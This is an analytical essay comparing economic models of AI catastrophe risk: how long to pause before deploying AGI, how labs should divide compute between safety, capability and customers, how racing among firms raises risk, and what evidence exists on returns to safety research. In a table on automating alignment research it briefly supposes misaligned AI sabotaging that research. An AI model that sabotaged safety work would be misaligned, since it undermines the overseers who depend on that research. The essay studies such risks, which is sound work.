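The best pause usually ends when one of these stages does. It lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. These results assume a 3 percent discount rate, a better life after the launch and some aversion to risk.

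Falling returns favour short pauses because the benefit of another month drops while the harm from waiting stays the same. In the 50 percent case, the risk is still about 26 percent after 1.3 years. Another year of work would raise the chance of success only from about 74 to 75 percent, and about 2.5 percent of people would die in the meantime. The pause is short because further research would reduce the risk so slowly, even though launching is still extremely dangerous.

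The burst of progress is also a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, with 5 percent safety progress a year until then, and the risk today is 20 or 50 percent. If the decision-maker could choose the arrival date, the best plan would be to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he doubts that anyone can change the arrival date much.

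His decision-maker can also respond to evidence. In one version, the initial risk is unknown and developers test the system as they make it safer. The best policy launches sooner when tests go well and waits when they go badly. Compared with the best fixed-length pause, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years in the first scenario. In a scenario with faster progress in the third stage, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years. Gan's regulator can't respond this way because it commits to a rule beforehand. Real regulators could presumably revise a pause as they learned how productive safety research was, so uncertainty would do less harm than it does in Gan's model.

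### Early or late

Gan's main scenario favours a pause at the start of takeoff, while Bostrom recommends one near the end. They disagree partly about how much more productive safety research becomes, and neither has data for the figures they use. Gan considers at most a tripling over the takeoff. Bostrom assumes that progress jumps from 5 or 10 percent a year to 70 percent when AGI becomes available, an 11- to 23-fold increase in the underlying rate.

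Gan and Bostrom also start from very different views of current research. In Gan's fit, research reduces risk by 64 percent a year, which is close to the rate Bostrom expects only during a burst of a few months. If safety research at its usual share reduced risk by 10 percent a year, its productivity would be about a tenth of Gan's fitted value, far below the 0.57 his two promises require.

The larger disagreement is over how dangerous the model is during the pause. In Bostrom's main calculations, an AGI poses no danger until it is launched, so the only losses from waiting are delayed benefits and deaths from ordinary causes. In Gan's scenario, the final model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and at full speed its state risk reaches about 0.6 a month. Holding such a model for 3.6 months would carry a roughly 84 percent chance of catastrophe, even if safety research advanced at Bostrom's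 fastest rate during that time.

A late pause is therefore a good plan only if developers can keep the finished system securely contained while they study it. In that case, it is probably the most productive time for safety research. Otherwise, they need to pause earlier, with models that are less informative but also less dangerous. Bostrom notes that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and that this would shorten the best pause.

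### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A pause may lower risk even if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, followed by the usual research share, reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in that case. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory develops faster afterwards and spends less time with each dangerous model. The pause adds 0.03 to total risk, and the faster development removes 0.20. Pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the risk, because the model in use during the pause is too dangerous.

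This benefit depends on transition risk rising only in proportion to speed. Bostrom lists the same build-up of computing power among the ways a pause could backfire, since it might lead to explosive advances once the pause ends. If faster development makes each advance more dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, catching up could add more risk than it removes. Learn-then-replay avoids this problem by holding the laboratory to its original pace, but someone has to enforce that pace after the pause ends.

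Bostrom also worries that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it would end when a competitor caught up. But he estimates that any developer's lead is now a few months. That might be long enough for the 3.6-month burst of safety progress he hopes for, but not for the 17.2 months of learning in Gan's scenario.

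## Dividing compute between speed and safety, alone and among rivals

Instead of pausing capability research, a laboratory can continue it and use more of its computing power for safety, but that leaves less for customers or capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks which of the two should get less. The scenario is the same 18-month takeoff as before, starting with 50 percent of computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

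### Taking computing power from customers or from research

If the computing power for safety research comes from customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent and every advance arrives on its original date. AI slows down only if the computing power comes from capability research. Gan starts from an allocation in which safety's share has already risen to 14.8 percent by reducing customers' share. Moving another percentage point from capability research to safety then delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days.

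In the baseline, taking a percentage point of compute from research lowers total risk by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because the extra time for learning outweighs the longer exposure to dangerous models.

Delay also has a cost for customers. Once the takeoff ends, the laboratory in the model no longer needs capability research, and customers may be able to use the computing power it releases. The longer the takeoff lasts, the longer they wait for it. The table converts Gan's figures into days of average service during the takeoff:

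| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Fall in total risk H | Service lost | Fall in H per month of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 6.9 days | 0.15 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the computing power it releases | 0.041 | 11.6 days | 0.11 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 6.5 days | 0.19 |

Customers would end up with 95 percent of computing power if they could use everything that research releases, and with 45 percent if they could use none of it. If they can use more than 63.5 percent after the takeoff, taking extra computing power for safety from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below that break-even point, the reverse is true.

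The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to several assumptions that nobody has measured well:

| Assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source if customers can use everything released | Cheaper source if they can use nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | customers | research |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, instead of half | 75.2% | customers | research |
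| Nine tenths needs none | 116% | research | research |
| Returns exponent q of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 95% | about equal | research |
| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38.2% | customers | customers |
| Capability research uses 65% of computing power instead of 50% | 97.4% | research | research |
| Doubling services adds 19% to their value instead of 41% | 240% | research | research |
| Doubling services adds 68% to their value | 42.9% | customers | customers |

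If nine tenths of safety learning comes from experience with deployed models, extra computing power speeds up only the remaining tenth, whereas slower development gives all the learning more time. The threshold then exceeds 100 percent, so capability research should be worthwhile regardless of how much customers can use.

But slowing capability research by itself raises total risk if the productivity of safety research is below about 16 percent of the fitted value, which it could easily be. In that case, the extra months of exposure add more risk than researchers remove with the little they learn.

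Gan's evidence about laboratories and markets favours slowing capability research over taking computing power from customers. Slowing research sacrifices less value in every case once research's share of spending on computing power exceeds 64 percent. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of this spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. Short-run estimates of demand also suggest that the value of additional AI services falls quickly as supply grows, which would increase the value lost by taking computing power from customers. This evidence gives reasonable grounds for doubting the baseline answer, but the productivity of safety research is too uncertain to settle the matter.

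### How far risk falls

In the main comparisons, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about 2.1 months' worth. If customers pay for all the extra safety research, the results are:

| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe if full speed carries 75% | If full speed carries 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% | 25% |
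| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| 25.8% for about the first year, then 5% | 52% | 14% |
| Best schedule with twelve steps | 51% | 14% |

The best schedule cuts total risk, H, by 49 percent in both columns. The cuts are equal because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive in both cases, so the fall from 25 to 14 percent is not independent support for the fall from 75 to 51 percent.

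Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most another 0.9 percentage points. At this limit on lost services, where the cuts fall matters much less than whether the extra safety research happens. If the limit is six times as high, also cutting capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by another 9 to 16 points.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the returns to safety effort. The next table uses Gan's formulas and varies only q. In every row, customers make the same sacrifice and safety gets 14.8 percent.

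| q | Speed of safety learning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.16 times the usual speed | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1.36 times | 58% |
| 1 | 1.98 times | 32% |
| 1.5 | 3.04 times | 11% |

Safety research could also be less productive than the fit implies, while the underlying danger stays the same. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 98 percent. Raising safety's share of compute to 14.5 percent by taking compute from customers lowers that chance only to 97 percent.

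### Why early safety work is cheap

The best schedule starts by allocating more than a third of computing power to safety, then lowers that share in steps. The share returns to 5 percent around month 15, when capability is halfway to its endpoint. Three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the next three months.

The larger reason is that serving customers becomes more valuable over time. By month 15, the laboratory has nearly six times as much computing power and much better models, so giving up the same share of that power deprives customers of about four times as much value as at the start. Early knowledge also protects against all of the later danger, but this is a smaller reason because most of the danger still lies ahead at month 15.

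This conclusion relies on the baseline's odd assumption that safety learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, regardless of the total. Researchers learn no more per month from 5 percent of an eightfold larger stock than they did from 5 percent at the start. If the part of safety learning that uses computing power instead grows with the square root of the total, the growth of computing power is no longer a reason to do safety work early. Early work still has some advantage, because better models make customer service more valuable and knowledge gained early protects for longer.

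The schedule could reverse if safety research became much more productive during the takeoff. Gan calculates that its productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold, and even that might not be enough. Someone who expects an 11- to 23-fold jump once AGI exists, as Bostrom does, therefore has little reason to accept Gan's advice on timing.

The advice also conflicts with the growth models, in which people put more into safety as they get richer. In Gan's model, the regulator gives a unit of lost service the same weight in every month, however much service customers already have, and the danger ends with the takeoff. Neither assumption holds in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

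### Competitors that share a pool of resources

Gan's single laboratory obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead study firms racing to build AGI, each of which divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Prioritizing speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while prioritizing safety lowers the risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays the AGI.

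Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk from AGI once someone builds it. Suppose firms compete in a simple contest where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. Going 1 percent faster doesn't change a monopolist's chance of winning, but it raises the chance by about 0.5 percent for one of two equal firms and by about 0.9 percent for one of ten. With more rivals, more of the benefit from extra speed comes from lowering their chances of winning, so each firm moves resources from safety to speed.

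The result depends on speed and safety competing for the same resources. It would be weaker if capability research also produced much safety knowledge, as in the models where η is high.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the risk from it may rise or fall. Which happens depends on whether the market is above or below the same critical size, apparently measured in competing firms. Above that size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

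According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can do more safety work alongside capability work. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. When there are many firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

### When cheaper computing power raises risk

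Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a different condition for whether extra resources help, and theirs depends directly on returns. Firms buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a firm's chance of winning but also makes its system harder to keep safe. In the notation used so far, with k as a new exponent for performance, the model is

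performance ∝ (computing power for performance)^k

odds of avoiding disaster ∝ (computing power for safety)^q / performance^a

If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(q − ak). When q is larger than ak, more computing power makes the firm safer even if it does not change how it divides that computing power. When q is smaller, performance outruns safety. For example, suppose q and k are both one half and a firm starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster:

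| How strongly performance raises danger (a) | Effect of doubling all computing power on the odds of avoiding disaster | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 83% |
| 1 | × 1 | 80% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 74% |

Firms might change the division when prices change, so Jensen and colleagues solve for the choices of two identical competitors. They again find that cheaper computing power lowers risk if q is above ak and raises it if q is below. Safety spending has diminishing returns in all three rows. As in the growth models, the effect on risk depends on how those returns compare with the returns to performance, so a government can't decide whether to tax or subsidise computing power from diminishing returns alone.

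In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether extra resources help depends on the number of firms. Jensen and colleagues fix that number at two and vary the exponents. Both the number of firms and the exponents could matter in practice, and neither model supports a general presumption that less computing power means less risk.

Subsidising a single firm can have a different effect if the subsidy is large. A small subsidy may raise risk for the reasons above, but a large enough one puts the firm so far ahead of its rival that it no longer needs to hurry and can spend its cheap computing power on safety. In the model, the chance of disaster then approaches zero. The reduction in competitive pressure is plausible, but near-zero risk also requires that enough computing power can achieve any level of safety. If part of the risk remains however much research is done, as in Jones's 2025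 model, even an unlimited subsidy cannot eliminate it.

A government would also have to choose the right firm to subsidise. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a firm only slightly more concerned about safety than its competitors often raises risk, whereas subsidising one much more concerned usually lowers it.

### When firms cannot buy safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop at each moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed, but not how much to spend on safety. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate whatever they do. Neither firm faces any danger while the more advanced one is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both face a hazard rate that may rise with how far ahead of the threshold that firm is.

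This is the calendar-time assumption in a strategic setting, so firms can reduce danger only by waiting.

They do sometimes wait. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold:

- At low hazard, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour.
- At intermediate hazard, racing and pacing (slowing down to stay with the threshold) are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
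- At high hazard, only pacing survives.

The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so if two firms are level and one pauses while the other races, the pausing firm loses profits without reducing the hazard. A firm that is ahead can reduce the hazard by pausing, and it prefers to do so when the hazard is high.

Faster safety progress favours pacing, but racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Racing firms then move past the threshold slowly, so racing adds only a little danger and a little profit, and either can be the larger of the two.

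A numerical example based on their formulas shows how much the speed of safety progress still matters. Suppose the profits of two equal firms grow 10 percent a year when both race, and they discount profits at 15 percent. Each year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds 0.4 percentage points to the annual hazard rate. Both firms then prefer racing to pacing in every row:

| Speed of safety progress, compared with the maximum speed of capability | Chance of disaster within 50 years if both race |
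|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 5% |

Racing is therefore a poor measure of danger, since the same behaviour can be nearly harmless or almost certainly fatal.

Firms in this example also have reasons to race besides competition. Two equal firms that could make a binding agreement would still race, because they count only their own profits and discount them heavily. An agreement would help at intermediate hazard, where both firms could be better off pacing. At low hazard, only someone who gives weight to everyone else's losses has a reason to slow them down.

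Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### How much a race speeds up the takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much more slowly laboratories would develop AI without a race. In the model, three laboratories compete for commercial leadership, and each chooses how much computing power to put into capability research. Safety research's share of computing power stays at 5 percent. When the laboratories race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

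The difference arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, and because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a prize that one of the three will win anyway. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers total risk by at least 0.083, whereas under a common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

The 18-month figure comes from an assumption, since Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research. The 69-month figure is also hard to take literally, because capability research gets only 0.06 percent of computing power under the common rule, and the takeoff finishes only because total computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in the meantime. The comparison gives good reason to think a race could greatly increase speed, but the exact factor means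 little.

One laboratory acting alone achieves much less. If it adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. UChicago Harris describes a similar but more hopeful result, in which a credible commitment to caution leads competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when one laboratory makes a small cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what every survivor receives, and speed up if it is small.

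### What changes with the returns to safety research

Gan also varies the productivity of safety research while keeping the underlying danger and the strength of the contest fixed:

| Productivity, compared with the fitted value | Chance of catastrophe if research shares stay at 50% | Chance of catastrophe after racing laboratories respond | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
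| 0.75 times | 86% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Equal | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

When safety research improves, racing laboratories speed up, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. The same happens if regulators require more safety work. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54 percent. By Gan's formulas, the chance would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had kept its 50 percent share.

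The gap between racing and a common rule is large in every row of the table, which suggests that it comes mainly from competition. But if safety research achieves nothing, delay only adds danger, so even a common rule would not slow development and the gap would disappear. Competition leads laboratories to go faster than they would choose to together, but whether going slower would make them safer depends on the returns to safety research. The table leaves out very low productivity, such as a tenth of the fitted value, so it gives little evidence about the gap if current safety research is weak.

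Several other results depend more on competition than on returns to safety research. Rivals have an incentive to shift resources towards speed whenever part of the reward goes to whoever is first, and one firm's restraint achieves less than restraint by all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives an extreme case in which a catastrophe hurts every competitor whatever each of them does, so its severity does not affect how soon they choose to deploy.

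That conclusion is too strong for races in which a firm can affect the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can stop to let safety catch up, and firms will not race forever if the hazard is high enough. Whether severe danger deters a race therefore depends on how much one firm can reduce that danger by holding back.

The case for particular policies depends much more on returns. Cheaper computing power lowers risk for some values of q, k and a and raises it for others. Computing power for safety should come from capability research if most learning comes with time, but from serving customers if safety research is very unproductive. So a government could be confident that competition pushes laboratories to go too fast and still not know whether to tax computing power, subsidise it or move it from one use to another.

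## What is known about the actual returns to safety research

Choosing between those policies would require an estimate of how much safety research lowers the hazard rate, and nobody has measured this directly. The models require estimates of how much a given amount of effort lowers the hazard rate today, and of how that effect changes as effort grows (λ, q or p), as safety knowledge accumulates (φ) and as AI becomes more capable (η).

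The returns to safety research are hard to estimate from history because the kind of catastrophe it aims to prevent has never happened. Suppose the research cut the annual risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from about 90 to 95 percent, so surviving the decade would be very weak evidence that the research had worked.

Cunningham and colleagues show that, when growth is steady, the return to ordinary research equals the growth rate of its results divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio, λ/(1−φ), also determines the safe speed limit. A laboratory could work out how fast its safety effort grows from its spending on staff and computing power. But safety knowledge has no agreed unit, so nobody can measure how fast it grows. The available evidence on the returns to safety research comes mainly from expert judgement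 and other fields of research.

### Expert judgement about safety spending

Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive their lower bound for p, 86.7, from a single estimate by Shulman and Thornley. It holds that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. The calculation has three steps:

- The spending multiplies the risk by at most 1 − 0.1/1.85, or 0.946.
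- World consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year. If it grows 2 percent a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, ten years of consumption are worth about $626 trillion today. Spending $400 billion therefore means giving up 0.064 percent of consumption and keeping a share x of 0.99936.
- The hazard rate is proportional to x^p, so p has to be at least log(0.946)/log(0.99936), or about 86.7.

The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, as is the forecast to which Gan fits his yield of 8.3 percent a month. The argument for it is that the spending would probably prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. This claim is modest, but p depends heavily on it. If the true reduction were 0.01 points, p would be about 8.5, and if it were 0.001 points, about 0.85. The lower figure is below the value of a in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, so catastrophe would be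 certain in their model.

The estimate is better evidence that returns diminish than it is for any particular value of p. If all spending reduced risk at the same rate as the first $400 billion, giving up 1.2 percent of consumption would remove all the risk and further spending could achieve nothing, so returns must fall at some point. Giving up 0.064 percent of consumption is estimated to remove 5.4 percent of the risk, about 85 times its proportional share, so this argument would fail if the estimate were too high by more than that factor. That margin is smaller than the three orders of magnitude Trammell and Aschenbrenner give.

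Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the calculation gives no reason to think that p is constant. With a constant p of 86.7, giving up 1 percent of consumption would remove 58 percent of the risk. If spending instead worked very well against a tenth of the risk and not at all against the rest, the estimate would fit equally well, because the first $400 billion could still remove 5.4 percent of the risk. But giving up 1 percent of consumption would then remove only 10 percent.

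The long-run results in their model depend on what happens when society already gives up nearly all of its potential consumption for safety, so an estimate for the first 0.064 percent is not much of a guide to them. The estimate supports the assumption of diminishing returns and suggests that the world could cut risk cheaply now, but whether p stays above a in the long run still has to be assumed.

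The estimate is also only loosely about AI. Most of the $400 billion would pay for defences against pandemics, and at most about $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The 1.85 percent is the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a broader category than the complete and permanent loss in the model.

The same estimate would be extremely good news in Jones's 2025 model. If half of the risk is removable, as in his baseline, spending 5 percent of one year's consumption would remove nearly two thirds of the removable part. His baseline assumes that removing half of that part takes a whole year's GDP. Economists who appear to agree that safety spending has diminishing returns can thus disagree widely about how much the first dollars achieve.

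### Returns in other fields of research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. They found that the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, they found that research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years.

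They also estimate how quickly research gets harder as a field advances, and their figures imply a value of λ/(1−φ) for each field. The last column below shows what the safe speed limit would be if safety research had the same returns as that field, assuming a and b equal 1 and safety effort grows 20 percent a year.

| Field | Implied λ/(1−φ) | Safe speed limit for capability |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 | 100% a year |
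| Sales of publicly traded firms | 0.9 | 18% |
| American economy | 0.29 | 6% |
| Soybean yields, including research on crop protection | 0.26 | 5% |
| Corn yields, research on seeds only | 0.14 | 3% |

Research gets harder in all five fields, but the speed limits differ by a factor of 36. Safety research probably has diminishing returns, but with a range this wide, we can infer almost nothing from that about how fast capability can safely grow. In one exception to the general pattern, research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 percent a year when Bloom and colleagues included research on crop protection.

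Medical research is probably the closest analogue to safety research, because it also aims to lower a hazard rate. Bloom and colleagues measure its results in years of life saved, which depend on the percentage fall in the death rate from a disease. This measure resembles the scale Gan uses for safety knowledge.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on a disease by the number of scientific publications about it. Each published clinical trial on cancer saved more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006. For heart disease, years of life saved per publication fell by a factor of about 5 between 1968 and 2011. Some of this decline may come from the measure itself, since fewer years remain to be saved once a disease kills fewer people. Still, the results weaken the assumption that each halving of a hazard is as easy as the last.

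The same data give some reason for optimism about young fields. The productivity of cancer research rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. AI safety could still be in that early phase. If so, its recent record would overstate how productive it will be later.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the usual interpretation. They find that firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to, while growth that patents do not account for has declined. The equivalent in safety research would be more useful-looking methods without a matching fall in risk. Estimating φ by counting safety papers could therefore give an encouraging but misleading picture of the hazard rate.

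### Logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives a theoretical reason to expect diminishing returns in most fields. A field might have ten problems that each take a month of work, ten that each take ten months and ten that each take a hundred. If the problems are equally valuable and researchers solve the easiest first, each group of ten brings the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before. The total benefit therefore grows with the logarithm of total effort, so every doubling of effort adds about the same amount.

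The argument assumes that problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest. It does not require researchers to know which problems are easy. In one of his examples, researchers work on 100 problems in parallel, and extra work after 1,000 units of effort is about a quarter as valuable as it was after 200. Under exactly logarithmic returns, it would be a fifth as valuable.

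In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt compares the prediction of logarithmic returns with data. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, which fits the prediction. He also cites a study that found that the number of first-rate contributors in mature fields grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, but in young fields it grew with the square root, which is much faster.

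Putting logarithmic returns into the growth models requires deciding what counts as a benefit. If each solved problem removes the same percentage of the remaining hazard, the hazard rate falls as a power of total research effort. This is equivalent to λ = 1 and φ = 0 in the equation for safety knowledge. If a and b equal 1 and effort grows 20 percent a year, the safe speed limit is 20 percent. Logarithmic returns are thus compatible with long-run safety, as long as safety effort keeps growing exponentially.

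A short takeoff would be much more dangerous if each halving of the hazard took more research than the last. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power on safety, for a total of about 17 months. If each halving instead required total research to double, and the first still took 2.9 months, each later one would take twice as long as the one before. At constant effort, the laboratory would then need nearly 14 years.

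Alignment probably does not meet the conditions for logarithmic returns. One central problem might account for most of the danger, in which case progress would come in jumps. Some protective measures also achieve nothing until they are complete. A vaccine, for example, protects nobody until it has been developed, produced and distributed. Returns to effort are increasing up to that point. The logarithmic rule is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else about a field, but it is weak evidence about any particular value of λ or φ for AI safety.

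### Returns to AI research

Safety depends on how the returns to safety research compare with the returns to capability research, and there is more evidence about the latter. Forethought reports estimates of how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Under steady growth, this number is again λ/(1−φ).

The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for related areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. All five are well above the 0.29 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the economy as a whole.

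If capability research has the returns of image recognition, safety research has those of the average industry, and effort in both grows equally fast, capability grows almost five times as fast as safety knowledge. The hazard rate would then fall only if b were almost five times as large as a, and Aschenbrenner's assumption of equal returns would be badly wrong. The assumption would be roughly right if safety research resembled other AI research, and there is some reason to think it does, because much of it consists of training models and running experiments.

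The estimates of returns to capability research may be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some apparent software progress may have been possible only because researchers had more computing power. The estimates are also based on the efficiency of training a model, and nobody knows whether returns are similar for the efficiency of running one.

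The estimated return depends on which inputs are counted, as figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues show. One estimate is that algorithms for the main stage of training improve threefold a year, while the total staff of frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If staff were the only input, the return would be between 1.0 and 1.6. But experiments also need computing power. If staff and computing power each account for half of research spending, and staff grow 2.5-fold a year and computing power fourfold, the return is about 0.95.

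Another estimate puts algorithmic progress at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. This gap gives some support to the worry that software progress depends on scale. If staff are counted as the only input, the 1.5-fold figure implies a return of 0.4 to 0.6.

These estimates support the assumption that capability research has higher returns than most research, though the margin is uncertain. They do not establish how high the returns to safety research are.

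### Which research AI will speed up first

In January 2026, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicted that AI would speed up most areas of capability research tenfold before doing the same for safety research. This prediction is relevant to both η and the lag before AI automates safety work.

It scores five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed up the work more easily. The ratings combine the author's own judgement with ratings from three AI models. The averages for each factor are:

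| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
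| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Four of the five capability areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is research on better algorithms for the main stage of training, which needs a lot of computing power. Among the safety areas, testing for dangerous capabilities scores highest at 5.93. Alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04, because it depends on insight and researchers can't easily tell whether they are making progress.

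The forecast took about a week of work, and its author asks readers to take the conclusions lightly, especially because they are sensitive to the weights. The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, since safety research has much worse feedback but is much less limited by computing power. Recalculating the scores with double the weight on computing power reduces the gap between the averages from 1.24 points to 0.14, while removing the risk of sabotage still leaves a gap of 0.94.

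One commenter disagreed, arguing that capability experiments become slower as AI improves. To improve a model that can do a week's work, researchers have to test it on week-long tasks or find a faster substitute. Many kinds of alignment research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. If this is right, the advantage of capability research may shrink just as automation becomes important.

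The forecast somewhat supports the assumption that safety research falls behind at first, mainly because its reasoning about feedback is plausible. But the scores can't be converted into years or a value of η. A gap of 1.24 points could mean a lag of a few months, which would do little harm in the earlier example of delayed automation, or a lag of several years, which could be disastrous. Even if safety research does fall behind at first, AI could still help it enough in the long run, because η could exceed the threshold at which the speed limit disappears.

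The order is also partly a choice. Under one proposal in the forecast, a company would use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capability. In the earlier example, shortening the lag by one month would lower the peak hazard by about 6 percent. Safety researchers could also turn more of their problems into ones with measurable results.

### Whether safety knowledge carries over

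Gan's main scenario assumes that early safety knowledge keeps its full value throughout the takeoff. There is little direct evidence on this. Researchers could test it by applying one unchanged safety method to several generations of models and comparing independent audits of each. If the method worked less well each time, the comparison would show how fast old knowledge loses value.

Such audits would have to look at more than whether the models caused harm, since a weak model may be harmless only because A is still small, whatever the values of b and B.

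The harm from safety knowledge becoming obsolete depends on how much time researchers have to replace it. In one example, each doubling of capability makes a fifth of existing safety knowledge useless, φ is one half, safety effort grows 20 percent a year and capability grows 10 percent. In the long run, the hazard rate is about 35 percent higher than it would be without this loss, but the safe speed limit is unchanged because researchers replace lost knowledge more easily than they produce new knowledge. A takeoff of 18 months leaves little time to replace anything, so losing early knowledge does much more harm.
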